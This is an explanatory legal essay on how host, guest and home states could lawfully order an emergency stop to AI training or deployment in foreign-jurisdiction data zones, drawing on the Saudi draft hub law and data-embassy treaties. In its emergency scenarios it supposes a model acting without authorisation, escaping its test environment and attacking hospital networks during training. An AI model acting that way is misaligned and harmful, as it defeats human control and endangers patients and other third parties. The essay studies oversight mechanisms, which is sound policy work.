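# Emergency halts of AI training in foreign-jurisdiction data zones

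## What a foreign-jurisdiction data zone is and what a halt has to stop

A foreign-jurisdiction data zone (or "zone") is a data centre, or a marked-off part of one, that stands on one state's territory while another state's law governs its data and computing, to the extent the two states have agreed. Governments first used zones to keep copies of their own records abroad. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia proposed opening them to private companies, including AI companies. A company could then train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, in a building policed by one state but subject to another's law. If that training had to stop within the hour, it is not obvious who could order the halt or who would have to obey.

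A halt, in what follows, is an ordered stop to a training run, to a deployed model or to both, whether temporary or permanent.

### The parties

The host state is the state where the zone is located. Its grid powers the building and its police control the road outside. The guest state is the state whose law applies inside the zone; the Saudi draft calls it the Guest Country. A hosting agreement between them, which may be a treaty, statute, licence or contract, sets up the zone and divides authority over it.

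The operator runs the zone's computers day to day. The developer trains the model and holds its credentials, which are the passwords and cryptographic keys that let someone start, stop or copy it. One company can be both. A home state is the country where the developer or the operator is incorporated, so there are two home states if the companies are incorporated in different countries.

A single zone can easily involve four governments, each with its own reason to care. Suppose a US developer rents computing from an Emirati operator in a data centre outside Riyadh, under the law of an EU member state. Saudi Arabia is the host and the EU member is the guest, while the United States and the United Arab Emirates are home states. Saudi Arabia would not want an attack on a third country to come from its soil. The United States may see the model as an American asset, or as an American company's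 liability. The guest state brings its regulations. Nils Rauer, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*, suggested that a Saudi hub could let EU rules, including the AI Act, apply there without a complex procedure. The Emirati government might have to answer for what the operator's engineers did or failed to do.

### From backup copies to AI computing

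The idea began with Estonia's worry about losing its records. In 2007 a series of cyberattacks took down 58 Estonian websites at once, including those of the government, most newspapers and several banks, according to luxembourg.public.lu's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*. No data was lost, but Estonia began looking for a place abroad to keep its state systems running. For a time its diplomats carried hard drives to Estonian embassies. Allan Allmere, an adviser at Estonia's Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs, recalls in ITPro's *Data embassies and sovereign dispersion* that the government found two European countries open to a better arrangement. It chose Luxembourg partly because small states tend to be flexible and partly because the country had data centres with a Tier IV rating, the highest grade of fault tolerance.

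Estonia and Luxembourg signed their agreement on 20 June 2017, and an extension of the Estonian government's cloud has run in Luxembourg since 2018. Monaco, at two square kilometres, is too small for a second site at a safe distance. It signed a similar agreement with Luxembourg on 15 July 2021 and now keeps a twin of its government cloud there.

Data embassies are zones that a foreign government uses for its own data, with protections modelled on those of diplomatic premises. When Luxembourg's government asked parliament to approve the treaty on Estonia's data centre, it explained in the memorandum to the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation du „Agreement between the Grand Duchy* (2017) that the centre is not an embassy in law and that the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations does not apply to the agreement. The treaty does borrow from the Convention, above all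 the rule of inviolability, under which host authorities may not enter or seize protected premises without consent. luxembourg.public.lu describes the data centres as sovereign territory of the country that owns the data, but that page is promotional, and the memorandum is the better authority because it accompanied the treaty. Even a real embassy remains the territory of the state it stands in. A zone therefore has only the protections its hosting agreement grants.

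Estonia and Monaco both wanted systems that would keep working when something failed at home, whereas an emergency halt has to shut systems down. The 2017 drafters had little reason to think that the guest's own computing might be the danger, and their only exception to the ban on entry covers fire and similar threats to safety.

Gulf states adopted and expanded the model. Computer Weekly's *Data embassies and US embargo halt give Saudi AI hope* reported that Bahrain has had a data-embassy law since 2018 and that the UAE has made bilateral agreements with France and Italy. Saudi Arabia's Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST) opened a draft Global AI Hub Law to public comment on 14 April 2025. In its announcement, CST (2025) aimed one of the three proposed models at foreign countries and the other two at a new audience, "major AI and Cloud Computing companies".

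The draft calls a zone a hub. A Private Hub holds one foreign government's data and services, and that government operates the hub under its own law. An Extended Hub holds a private operator's data and services under the law of a guest state, which guarantees the operator's compliance. A Virtual Hub belongs to a service provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia, and its customers' content falls under the law and courts of the foreign state where those customers are based. Private and Extended Hubs need a treaty between Saudi Arabia and the guest state.

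A Private Hub is for the guest government's sole use, so a commercial developer could do a frontier training run there only if it were working for that government. A Virtual Hub would admit a US developer as a customer, but the provider may choose only the law of a country where the customer is domiciled or incorporated. For a US company that would normally be US law, so the guest state would also be the developer's home state. A US developer training under European law on Saudi soil would therefore probably use an Extended Hub, or a Virtual Hub whose customer is the developer's European subsidiary.

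Commentators disagree about which law governs the Extended Hub. The law firm CMS, in *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025), lists the guest state's laws as the governing law. EnterpriseAM, in *Sovereign AI data centers to land in the Kingdom*, reports that the operator manages the hub in compliance with Saudi law while the guest state oversees its own rules for the data. Both accounts could be right if Saudi law binds the operator as a business and the guest state's law binds what it does with the data. But a training run is both a business activity and a use of data, so it is hard to say which law would govern an order to stop one.

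The draft has little to do with AI as such, despite its title. CMS found that the term appears only in the title, and that the text refers to "advanced technologies" instead. Applying the law to a halt would stretch rules that were written to settle who governs stored data and that reserve powers for the Kingdom to intervene on national-security grounds.

The most recent version of the idea comes from G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, which launched a "Digital Embassies" offer at Davos on 20 January 2026. G42 (2026) compared sovereignty to "a flag that travels with a workload". Agreements between governments settle whose law applies, and Greenshield, a system that G42's subsidiary Core42 runs, enforces that law through controls on identity, access, data handling and audit. The workload may then move between sites and keep its jurisdiction. This complicates a halt, because an order that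 names a building may arrive after the computing has moved. But the launch statement is marketing, and it names no government that had signed. A day later, Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026) noted that the concept was not yet widely adopted.

### Where things stand

The Saudi draft is not law, as far as anyone has reported. Semafor described it in January 2026 as not yet enacted. The latest direct statement is in CMS's country guide, *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, which still described the draft as not enacted in the version available in May 2026 and added that it would not regulate AI systems or the governance of models. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Communications, Space, and Technology Commission closes consultation on draft Global AI Hub* (2025) ends with the close of the consultation on 14 May 2025. The July summary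 of DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia’s New Digital Economy* (2026) lists many new Saudi policies on AI and data but does not mention the hub law, which is weak evidence that it had still not been enacted.

None of these accounts reports a frontier training run in a zone of this kind, in Saudi Arabia or elsewhere. The closest case is the partnership between the US developer xAI and Humain, a Saudi AI company jointly owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund (the Public Investment Fund) and the oil company Aramco. Arab News (2026) reported that the Saudi communications minister held the partnership up as the example for other AI companies to follow. The two companies are to deploy xAI's model Grok and build large-scale computing in the kingdom. Humain designs its services for training as well as for running finished models, so the equipment would allow a training run. But the Arab News report mentions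 no foreign law governing the site, and without such a law the site is an ordinary Saudi data centre used by an American company.

### A training run and a deployed model

Training is a single calculation that the developer's software divides among tens of thousands of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. At each step, every group of chips processes its share of the data, then the groups exchange results and adjust the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves. No group can start the next step until the others have finished, so a run is easy to interrupt. If part of it fails and no spare takes over, the whole run stalls.

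Developers guard against this by saving checkpoints, copies of the model's state from which the run can resume. If the software saves one every hour, a sudden stop wipes out at most an hour's work, plus the time to restart. A temporary halt therefore sets the developer back fairly little, which should make them more willing to accept one on weak evidence. But checkpoints also make a permanent halt hard to guarantee, because anyone with the last checkpoint and enough accelerators may be able to continue the run elsewhere. To be permanent, a halt order has to cover the saved copies as well as the chips.

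A deployed model, by contrast, has finished training, and the operator has loaded copies of its weights onto many separate groups of accelerators. When a user sends a request, a routing program passes it to a copy with spare capacity. The copies do not wait for one another, so if one is shut down, the others take over its traffic. If every copy in the zone is shut down, the router may send users to copies in another country, and perhaps nobody will notice more than a short delay. Engineers build systems this way on purpose. In ITPro, Gartner analyst Daniel Nieto counts automated rerouting among the merits of a data embassy because it keeps public services running through a catastrophe, but it would also keep a dangerous model running.

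Typically, the deployed model is last year's and the model in training is its successor. They run as separate jobs under separate controls, and possibly separate teams, so cancelling the training job does not affect the model serving users, or vice versa. A single action would stop both only if it cut something they share, such as power, cooling or the network, and that would also stop everything else in the building.

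The distinction between training a model and using it is not sharp. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training, the model attempts tasks and is adjusted according to its scores. It already writes and runs code, uses software tools, and can reach outside systems if the barriers around it fail. Developers also use checkpoints internally well before any public release. If a regulator orders "training" to stop and means only the main training run, the developer could keep using a checkpoint saved that morning for internal tasks. A usable order would have to state whether it covers internal copies and stored checkpoints as well as the training run and the public service.

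### What counts as an emergency

The Luxembourg treaty does not define an AI emergency, and published accounts of the Saudi draft describe no definition either. A workable test is whether serious harm would happen, or become irreversible, before ordinary procedures such as negotiation or a court hearing could finish. Three kinds of event plausibly meet this test.

Loss of control occurs when a model takes actions that its developer did not authorise and the developer cannot reliably correct it with the usual commands. This can happen in training or after deployment. A halt then has to stop every running instance of the model, including any on machines outside the zone, so a halt that covers only one site may fail altogether.

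An attack is in progress when a person or the model itself is using the zone's computers against targets elsewhere, for instance to break into a hospital network. If a user is directing a deployed model, closing that user's account may be enough, and stopping the training run would not help the victims. If a model is carrying out the attack during its own training, the halt has to stop the training run.

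Model weights can be copied and stolen quickly. A model with one trillion weights at two bytes each makes a two-terabyte file, which a connection of ten gigabits per second can transfer in about 27 minutes. The urgent step is to close the outgoing link before the transfer finishes, because no action in the zone can recover the copy afterwards. The training run could in principle continue after the link is closed.

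A government might also want a zone switched off over an unpaid bill, a breach of data-protection rules, a dispute over export licences or a break in diplomatic relations. Some of these events are serious, and a government may well call them emergencies. But they leave time for notice and argument, so a power to act without either is much harder to justify.

### An imagined zone

No such run is on record, so this example is hypothetical. A zone in Saudi Arabia contains 250,000 accelerators, each drawing about 2 kilowatts including its share of servers, networking and cooling, for a total of 500 megawatts (MW). A US developer uses the zone under the law of a European guest state, and a separate operator runs the machines. One frontier model is being trained there while an earlier model serves users, and further copies of the earlier model are in data centres abroad.

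All of these figures are assumptions. The 2 kilowatts is a round number, and at 2.5 kilowatts the same power would supply 200,000 accelerators. The overall size, however, is based on a real plan. Computer Weekly reported that in May 2025 the chip maker Nvidia announced a deal with the Public Investment Fund for "several hundred thousand" of its Grace Blackwell chips over five years, using 500 MW, with 18,000 in the first stage. The government's planned Hexagon data centre in Riyadh is nearly as large, at 480 MW, according to Ata in *Saudi Arabia to build world's largest government data centre*.

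Firm commitments are much smaller than the imagined 500 MW zone. Amazon's cloud division and Humain expect to offer up to 50 MW in Saudi Arabia's first "AI Zone" by 2028, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026). The processor loan in Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* covers about 25 MW, enough for some 12,500 accelerators at the assumed 2 kilowatts each. But Humain aims for 3 gigawatts by 2030, six times the capacity of the imagined zone, so a site of that size is well within Saudi ambitions.

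## What the host state may lawfully do inside the zone

Whether Saudi police could lawfully enter the imagined zone and shut down the training run depends partly on what the Kingdom promised in the hosting agreement, and on the few excuses international law allows a state that breaks such a promise in an emergency. None of the published accounts of the draft Global AI Hub Law describes an express power to order a training run to stop. Saudi officials would have to derive one from the Kingdom's rights to enter a hub, to act against harmful processing and to end the arrangement.

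### Treaty or statute

The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) describes two legal foundations for a zone. Estonia's data centre in Luxembourg rests on a treaty, which gives it strong inviolability. Bahrain instead passed a law that lets foreign law govern designated cloud environments, with case-by-case approval. The Forum notes that a host can set up a zone more quickly by statute. The host can also withdraw the protection more quickly, because it can repeal its own statute, whereas Article 27 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a party to a treaty from using its domestic law to justify breaking it.

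The Saudi draft uses both methods. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) explains that a Virtual Hub, unlike the other two kinds of hub, does not need a treaty. The Kingdom need only approve a "designated foreign state". If Saudi police entered a Virtual Hub, the foreign government might therefore have no hosting treaty to complain under.

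Pinsent Masons reports a further clause, under which nothing in the law may prejudice the Kingdom's safety, national security, diplomatic relations or sovereignty. In a Saudi court, this clause could override almost any privilege the law grants. It would help Saudi Arabia against a guest country only if the bilateral agreement repeated it, and a competent negotiator for the guest would try to keep it out. The law has not yet been enacted. According to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*, it would take effect only 60 days after its publication in the Official Gazette, and until then a foreign company's data centre in Riyadh has no special status under it.

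### Private and Extended Hubs

A Private Hub's immunities cover staff, premises, communications, data and the "technology stack", within the bilateral agreement's limits. Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025), which summarises the draft by groups of articles, adds that the hub's operations must follow international law and must not compromise the Kingdom's infrastructure. The guest would breach that condition if a model attacked the Saudi grid during training, but the summary mentions no power to stop the computing in response.

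Lawyers and consultants describe the emergency exception differently, in ways that could decide a case. O'Connell (2025) writes in *KSA* that Saudi authorities may enter a Private Hub only to deal with critical threats, such as a fire or a national emergency. Al Tamimi & Company refer simply to intervention during emergencies. Singh, in *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law*, lists fires, floods and cybersecurity threats as grounds for access, and describes a power to intervene directly in a hub's operations when public safety is at risk.

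A model that has escaped its developer's control would be a cybersecurity threat if it were attacking networks, and might be a national emergency if the government declared one, but it is not a fire or a flood. O'Connell's narrower account of the Private Hub is a safer guide here than Singh's, which was written for a business consultancy and covers all three kinds of hub at once. Nobody explains who decides that an emergency exists, or whether officials who have entered may touch the computers. The exception plainly covers firefighters who cut the power to a burning hall. It would be much harder to use the same right of entry to stop a calculation in a building that is in no physical danger.

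The imagined zone would most likely be an Extended Hub. Al Tamimi & Company report that the provisions for Private Hubs also apply to Extended Hubs unless the parties agree otherwise, so the right of emergency entry would apply by default. The immunities of a Private Hub may not apply, however. CMS found that the draft appears to give Extended Hubs similar privileges but that its wording is "not crystal clear", and Singh describes the privileges as limited.

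Al Tamimi & Company also report that operators outside the Extended Hub remain subject to Saudi law unless they have a specific exemption. This may resolve the disagreement over whether Saudi or guest law binds the operator. Its servers could be under European law while its Riyadh office, bank accounts and off-site engineers were under Saudi law. A Saudi regulator could then serve an order on the Riyadh office without settling whether it may enter the hub. The guest state could fairly object that the order was aimed at activity inside the hub, but it would have to do so through diplomats while the operator's directors faced a Saudi penalty.

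### Virtual Hubs

Saudi Arabia keeps more control over a Virtual Hub. The provider is a Saudi company that needs Saudi approval, and the foreign state has exclusive jurisdiction only over "customer content", which according to Pinsent Masons includes software, applications and data that a customer stores, transmits or processes. A developer's training code and model weights probably fit that definition, but the provider's accelerators, cooling and staff do not. An order to delete a checkpoint would therefore intrude on the foreign state's jurisdiction. A careful Saudi official would instead order the provider to switch off two halls of machines, which could pass as ordinary regulation of a Saudi business.

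The draft also contains something close to an emergency power. Pinsent Masons report that the Kingdom may "take action" where its authorities reasonably consider that hosting or processing customer content could be a harmful act against the Kingdom or any other state. It may also act on the ground of interference in another state's internal affairs. The threshold is low because the act need only be potentially harmful, but a court or arbitrator could later review whether the authorities' view was reasonable.

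The clause fits some emergencies better than others. If a model in the zone were breaking into hospital networks in a third country, Saudi Arabia could act without waiting for that country to ask. It is less clear that the clause covers loss of control while the model has harmed nobody, and Saudi Arabia would have to argue that further processing could become a harmful act. Theft of the weights is even harder to fit under the clause because the immediate victim is a company, though the United States might regard the transfer of a frontier model to a rival government as an act against itself.

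The clause allows the Kingdom to take action under Saudi or international law, so it appears to preserve powers that exist elsewhere without creating new ones. An official who wanted to enter the building or cut its electricity would still need a police, emergency or electricity law that allowed it. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025) describes emergency and oversight rights over Virtual Hubs where national interests are at risk, but does not list the measures. Singh adds that the government may prohibit providers whose operations could disrupt public order. If such a ban took effect immediately, it would stop the provider's business, including the training run.

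Saudi courts would be of little use to a foreign government seeking an emergency halt. O'Connell explains that the courts and authorities of the designated state may order the production, disclosure or preservation of customer content, and that Saudi authorities will help to enforce orders that are "final and executable". A temporary injunction is not final, and none of those three kinds of order stops a training run. EnterpriseAM adds that Saudi authorities will help only as far as Saudi law permits. Saudi courts would presumably keep their normal jurisdiction over the provider itself, because it is a Saudi company. A Private Hub's immunities would probably defeat a Saudi court order, and an Extended Hub's position would depend on its agreement.

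### Ending the arrangement

The Council of Ministers, or a delegate, may terminate any hub agreement or cancel any approval to protect the Kingdom's safety, national security and sovereignty, or when diplomatic relations with the guest country end. Delegation is useful in an emergency because one minister can decide faster than a cabinet.

But the zone's protection continues for a time after the Kingdom terminates the arrangement. According to Pinsent Masons, the law still applies for 120 days, or longer if the notice provides for it, so that customers can move their data elsewhere. Al Tamimi & Company says the 120 days apply to Virtual Hubs, and that the privileges of Private and Extended Hubs last as long as the bilateral agreement specifies. A developer could finish some frontier training runs in 120 days, or copy every checkpoint abroad.

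A short suspension would suit an emergency much better, but the published accounts mention no power to suspend a hub for a day or a week. The draft provides for a competent authority that would approve and register hubs, monitor their compliance and, according to Al Tamimi & Company's summary, recommend and manage terminations or modifications. A quick modification might have the same effect as a suspension if the agreement allowed one without the guest's consent. The Council of Ministers has not yet named the authority, so it is unclear whether it would be a telecoms regulator, the state's data and AI agency or a body with staff on call at night. General treaty law offers little help, because a state that wants to suspend a treaty over the other side's serious breach must normally give three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency.

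### The Luxembourg agreement, and who may order what

The preamble to the 2017 *Agreement between the Republic of Estonia and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg* places the treaty "in the spirit of" the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations but calls the Convention "not sufficient" as a legal framework for hosting data and information systems. The two governments therefore wrote the protection they wanted into the treaty. As the Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026) summarises the arrangement, the host guarantees non-interference, security and continuous access, and the guest keeps authority over its data and systems. Luxembourg's exception for fire and similar threats to safety is narrower than Saudi Arabia's if O'Connell is right that the Saudi state may also enter in a national emergency.

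Luxembourg gave up little by promising this, because stopping the backup systems would mostly have harmed Estonia. A host that made the same promise to a commercial developer would give up much more.

| Zone | Host authorities | Guest or designated state | Operator or provider | No rule reported on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private Hub | May enter in an emergency; may terminate | May halt, since it makes the law and runs the hub | Same as the guest state | Whether officials who enter may stop the computing |
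| Extended Hub | Same right of entry unless otherwise agreed; Saudi law binds the operator outside the hub | May order a halt if its own law allows | May stop the machines it runs | Whose order prevails if host and guest disagree |
| Virtual Hub | May "take action" against harmful processing; may cancel approval | Has authority over customer content | Must obey Saudi law as a Saudi company | Whether "action" includes an immediate halt |
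| Estonia's centre in Luxembourg | May enter for fire and similar threats | Estonia controls its data and systems | Keeps the site running for Estonia | Any power for Luxembourg to stop the computing |

The operator's entries concern legal authority only. A company that may stop its machines may still lack the credentials to do so cleanly.

### Inviolability and its limits

Article 22 of the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations provides the strongest form of inviolability. Agents of the host state may not enter an embassy without the consent of the head of mission, and the host must protect the building against intrusion and damage. The article has no exception for emergencies, so strictly even firefighters need permission to enter. Governments considered an exception when they negotiated the Convention but left it out, largely because a host could invent or exaggerate an emergency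 to get inside.

Consulates have weaker protection. Under Article 31(2) of the 1963 Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, the host may presume consent to enter "in case of fire or other disaster requiring prompt protective action". A runaway training run could perhaps be such a disaster if it threatened lives and had to be stopped immediately. However, the wording suggests physical events, and a crime inside the building does not allow the host to presume consent. After Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul on 2 October 2018, Turkish police waited until 15 October, when Saudi Arabia let them in.

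A company-run hub could not directly claim the protection given to embassies or consulates. An embassy's premises are buildings used for the purposes of the mission, such as representing the state and negotiating with the host, and a consulate's are those used exclusively for consular work. Training a commercial model fits neither definition. The guest state could not solve this by calling the hub an embassy office, because it needs the host's express consent to open embassy offices outside the city where the embassy sits.

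An Extended Hub is therefore inviolable only as far as its bilateral agreement provides. Under the default in the Saudi draft, the host may enter in some emergencies, which makes the hub closer to a consulate than an embassy. If the guest negotiates embassy-level protection, the host loses its easiest lawful way into the building.

### The Libyan embassy siege

A host state can do little against true diplomatic inviolability, as Britain found in 1984. On 17 April, someone inside the Libyan People's Bureau, as Libya called its embassy in London, fired on a demonstration in St James's Square, killing a police officer, Yvonne Fletcher, and wounding several demonstrators. Police surrounded the building but did not go in. On 22 April, Britain broke off diplomatic relations and gave the staff a week to leave. The occupants left under escort on 27 April. Police searched the building only after its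 diplomatic status had ended, and found weapons inside.

The British government had an obvious crime, a known location and armed police outside, yet it took nearly two weeks to enter lawfully, and it let the suspects go. This procedure would be too slow for a training run that has to stop within the hour, but a host could still use the first part of it, closing the road and controlling who goes in without crossing the perimeter.

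Parliament responded with the Diplomatic and Consular Premises Act 1987. Under the Act, land counts as diplomatic premises in British law only while the Secretary of State accepts or consents to that status. The Secretary of State may withdraw it, taking account of public safety, national security and town planning, but only if satisfied that international law permits the withdrawal. The Act therefore gives British officials a clear procedure, but the Vienna Convention still binds Britain.

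The limits of the 1987 Act became clear in 2012, when Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, took refuge in Ecuador's embassy in London. British officials drew Ecuador's attention to the Act, Ecuador denounced this as a threat, and Britain did not use the power. Police waited almost seven years and entered in April 2019 at Ecuador's invitation. The termination power in the Saudi draft resembles the Act in that a minister can end a zone's status on security grounds. But the draft adds a transition period during which the privileges continue, so it would be slower in an emergency.

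### Necessity

A host that breaks its hosting agreement may still escape responsibility by showing necessity. The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, set out this rule in Article 25 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts and tribunals generally accept Article 25 as customary law. Its conditions are deliberately strict, and a state must meet all of them.

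Suppose the model in training has escaped its test environment and is attacking Saudi hospitals, and Saudi officials enter the zone and shut off the machines without any right to do so under the agreement. Article 25 requires that they acted to protect an essential interest, and patients' lives easily qualify. The Commission's commentary includes interests of the international community as a whole, so an attack on hospitals elsewhere could count too.

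The state must also show, with evidence and not mere apprehension, that the peril is grave and imminent. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's argument that environmental danger justified abandoning its share of a joint dam project on the Danube, because the Court found the dangers too uncertain. An attack in progress would pass this test, but a worrying result in a safety evaluation probably would not, even if many researchers thought it the more serious warning. The host might not hold the evidence it needs. The World Economic Forum's framework for digital embassies recommends letting guests use end-to-end encryption without intermediary keys, which would leave Saudi officials dependent on the developer's logs or on traces of the attack outside the zone.

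Breaking the agreement must be the only way to avert the danger, so the plea fails if a lawful method exists, even a more expensive or less convenient one. The host would have to show that it had asked the operator, developer and guest state to stop the run, or that there was no time to ask. Commission members had in mind the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. Britain bombed the wreck only after trying and failing to salvage the ship and contain its oil. If the developer in the imagined zone answered the telephone and had a working stop command, the Saudi plea would fail.

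Necessity also requires that the host's action not seriously impair an essential interest of the guest or of the international community. An abrupt stop loses the developer about an hour of training, which is hardly an essential interest of a European state. But a Private Hub might hold the guest's population register or payment systems, and cutting those off could seriously damage the whole country. The host therefore has a stronger necessity argument for halting a commercial training run than for shutting down the data embassies for which governments invented these protections.

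A state also may not plead necessity if the obligation excludes that defence. A guest would argue that by listing the emergencies that permit entry, the agreement excludes all others. The host would reply that the agreed exceptions cover ordinary cases and leave the general defence intact. Both readings are reasonable, and an explicit sentence in the agreement would avoid the dispute. The defence is also unavailable to a state that helped cause the danger. Under the commentary, the state's contribution must be substantial, so approving the data centre should not disqualify Saudi Arabia, but ignoring weeks of warnings about the training run might.

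Even if a plea of necessity succeeds, the host has to honour the agreement again once the danger passes, and it may owe compensation for the losses it caused. An official deciding whether to send in the police would also find it hard to predict whether a tribunal would accept the plea. Argentina pleaded necessity for its measures in the economic crisis of 2001–02, and arbitral tribunals that examined much the same events disagreed. One rejected the defence in a claim by the energy company Sempra, while another accepted it for part of the period in a claim by LG&E.

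### Why countermeasures do not open the door

A countermeasure is one state's breach of an obligation to a second state, made to bring the second state back into compliance after its own breach. A company's runaway model does not by itself put the guest state in breach. But in an Extended Hub, the guest state guarantees that the operator will comply with relevant laws and best practice. If the operator ignored them and the guest state refused to intervene, Saudi Arabia could argue that the guest state had broken its guarantee.

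The response would have to be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. The host must normally call on the guest to comply and offer to negotiate, although it may first take urgent steps to preserve its rights. Article 50 of the Commission's articles also requires it to respect the inviolability of diplomatic and consular agents, premises, archives and documents.

Diplomats most need their embassy to be protected from entry when their government is quarrelling with the host. If every grievance entitled the host to enter, embassy staff would be at risk in every dispute. The host can instead expel the diplomats or break off relations. The International Court of Justice reasoned along similar lines in 1980, when it held Iran responsible for the occupation of the US embassy in Tehran and rejected Iran's complaints about American conduct as a justification.

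A company-run hub is not diplomatic premises, so the plain words of Article 50 do not protect it from countermeasures. The host also has the better argument against a guest who claims that an agreement promising "diplomatic" inviolability imports the ban on countermeasures, unless the agreement spells the ban out. Article 50 exists to protect the safety of diplomatic relations, and a hall of accelerators contributes nothing to that. Briefly suspending a promise to supply electricity would be easier to defend as a countermeasure than forced entry, because the host can restore the supply afterwards and does not have to use force.

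### Cutting supply from outside the perimeter

The host state can disconnect the zone without entering it. A substation across the road and the duct that carries the fibre-optic cables are on ordinary Saudi ground unless the agreement includes them. Saudi engineers who opened a switch there would not violate the hub's inviolability in the narrow sense, because they would not have entered it. How much of the computing would stop depends on the zone's on-site power.

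The host state will usually have promised to maintain supply to the zone as well as to stay out of it, so cutting off supply from outside can still be unlawful. O'Connell reports that, under the bilateral agreements, the Kingdom will pledge to safeguard connectivity and resources. Al Tamimi & Company describe a similar duty to provide Private Hubs with protection and necessary resources, a duty that would apply to Extended Hubs by default. Deliberately disconnecting a zone would breach such a pledge unless the agreement made an exception for emergencies.

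Governments have objected to cutting off utilities even where no special agreement existed. In September 2009 Manuel Zelaya, the ousted president of Honduras, took refuge in the Brazilian embassy in Tegucigalpa. The de facto Honduran government cut the embassy's electricity, water and telephone lines. Members of the UN Security Council condemned the intimidation and called on the authorities to restore the services. Few governments accepted that Honduran forces had respected the embassy, even though they had not stormed it.

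The 1947 agreement between the United Nations and the United States on the UN's headquarters in New York contains a more precise supply clause. Under section 17, American authorities must use their powers, when the Secretary-General asks, to ensure that the headquarters district receives electricity, water, telephone and other public services on equitable terms. If a service is interrupted or threatened with interruption, they must give the UN's needs the same importance as those of essential US government agencies.

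Under a clause of this kind in a Saudi hosting agreement, the grid operator could reduce supply to the zone in a real shortage, provided that it gave essential ministries no higher priority. It could not single out the zone because officials feared what the machines were computing. Equal priority is a generous promise to make to a 500 MW customer, since a training run could then compete with hospitals and water plants for power during a heatwave. A host would do better to offer that priority to facilities that store a guest government's records than to those that run a commercial developer's chips.

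For a Virtual Hub, the question is mostly one of Saudi law and contract, because there may be no bilateral hosting agreement. The provider could complain to a Saudi court or regulator, and the developer could seek damages under its service contract. A foreign investor might also have a claim under an investment treaty between its home state and Saudi Arabia, but none of these claims would restore power immediately.

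### The Saudi powers behind an order

International law determines what Saudi Arabia owes the guest, but an official enforcing a halt also needs authority under Saudi law, which provides ample authority. Article 61 of the Basic Law of Governance, the Kingdom's 1992 constitutional text, allows the King to declare a state of emergency. Article 62 allows him to take urgent measures against a danger to the Kingdom's safety, territory, people or interests. A royal order under Article 62 would be the strongest domestic basis for a sudden halt, because the state would not have to define a training run as a fire, a crime or a grid fault.

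Article 81, however, provides that applying the Basic Law shall not prejudice the Kingdom's treaties and agreements with other states and international organisations. A guest country could cite it to argue that even the King's emergency powers do not apply inside the hub. No Saudi court is likely to delay an emergency order from the King, so the argument would have more force in diplomatic talks than against officials enforcing the order at the hub.

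Police powers are narrower. The Law of Criminal Procedure generally requires a warrant for a search, with exceptions for events such as a fire, a call for help from inside or the pursuit of a suspect. The Anti-Cyber Crime Law of 2007 makes unauthorised access to computer systems a crime. It allows a court to confiscate equipment and, if the owner knew of the offence, to close the place that provided the service. The closure power could apply if a user rented the zone to mount an attack and the provider knew. It is harder to apply when a model attacks someone during training and no person intended the attack. A court case would also take longer than the emergency.

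Electricity law gives the state a weaker basis for cutting power to the zone than its control of the industry does. The grid operator may disconnect customers to keep the network stable, and the electricity regulator licenses suppliers. These powers exist to keep supply safe and reliable, so they would apply if the zone's demand were destabilising the grid, but not if the only concern were the model being trained there. However, the government controls the Saudi Electricity Company, whose subsidiary runs the transmission network, so a minister could probably have the zone disconnected with a telephone call, before lawyers had looked for a legal basis.

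## How the guest state or the company's home state can order a halt

A government outside Saudi Arabia cannot send police to the imagined zone or order the Saudi grid operator to cut its power. It has to act through people and companies subject to its own law. The United States can act through the developer's managers and engineers at home, and the European guest state can act through whichever companies have agreed to follow its law. This may be enough, because an engineer with the right credentials can stop a training run from another continent. But the government also needs a law that lets it give the order, and few governments have passed one with AI in mind.

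### Making law abroad and enforcing it there

International lawyers distinguish a state's right to make rules (jurisdiction to prescribe) from its right to compel obedience by arrest, seizure or inspection (jurisdiction to enforce). A state may usually compel obedience only within its borders, but its rules can often apply abroad. It may regulate what its nationals do anywhere in the world, and a company normally has the nationality of the state where it is incorporated.

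The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, made this distinction in the *Lotus* case of 1927. A French steamer had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight people, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch when he came ashore in Constantinople. The Court found that the prosecution did not violate international law, but it also held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless a rule of international law, such as a treaty, permits it.

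American law could therefore make it an offence for the developer to continue its training run outside Riyadh, and an American judge could jail its executives for contempt if they ignored an order to stop. But US marshals who flew to Riyadh and disconnected the computers would violate Saudi sovereignty, even with a valid US court order. Likewise, even if Saudi Arabia has agreed that the guest state's law applies in the hub, the guest's inspectors would need a separate clause to let them in. A Private Hub mostly avoids this difficulty because the guest runs it and can instruct its own staff to stop.

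States disagree on whether officials breach another country's sovereignty by remotely operating computers there. In 2000, FBI agents lured two Russian hackers to Seattle with a fake job interview, captured their passwords and used them to download evidence from computers in Russia. An American judge accepted the evidence, but Russia's security service opened a criminal case against one of the agents. Saudi Arabia could make a similar complaint if US officials logged into the zone with the developer's credentials and stopped the training run themselves.

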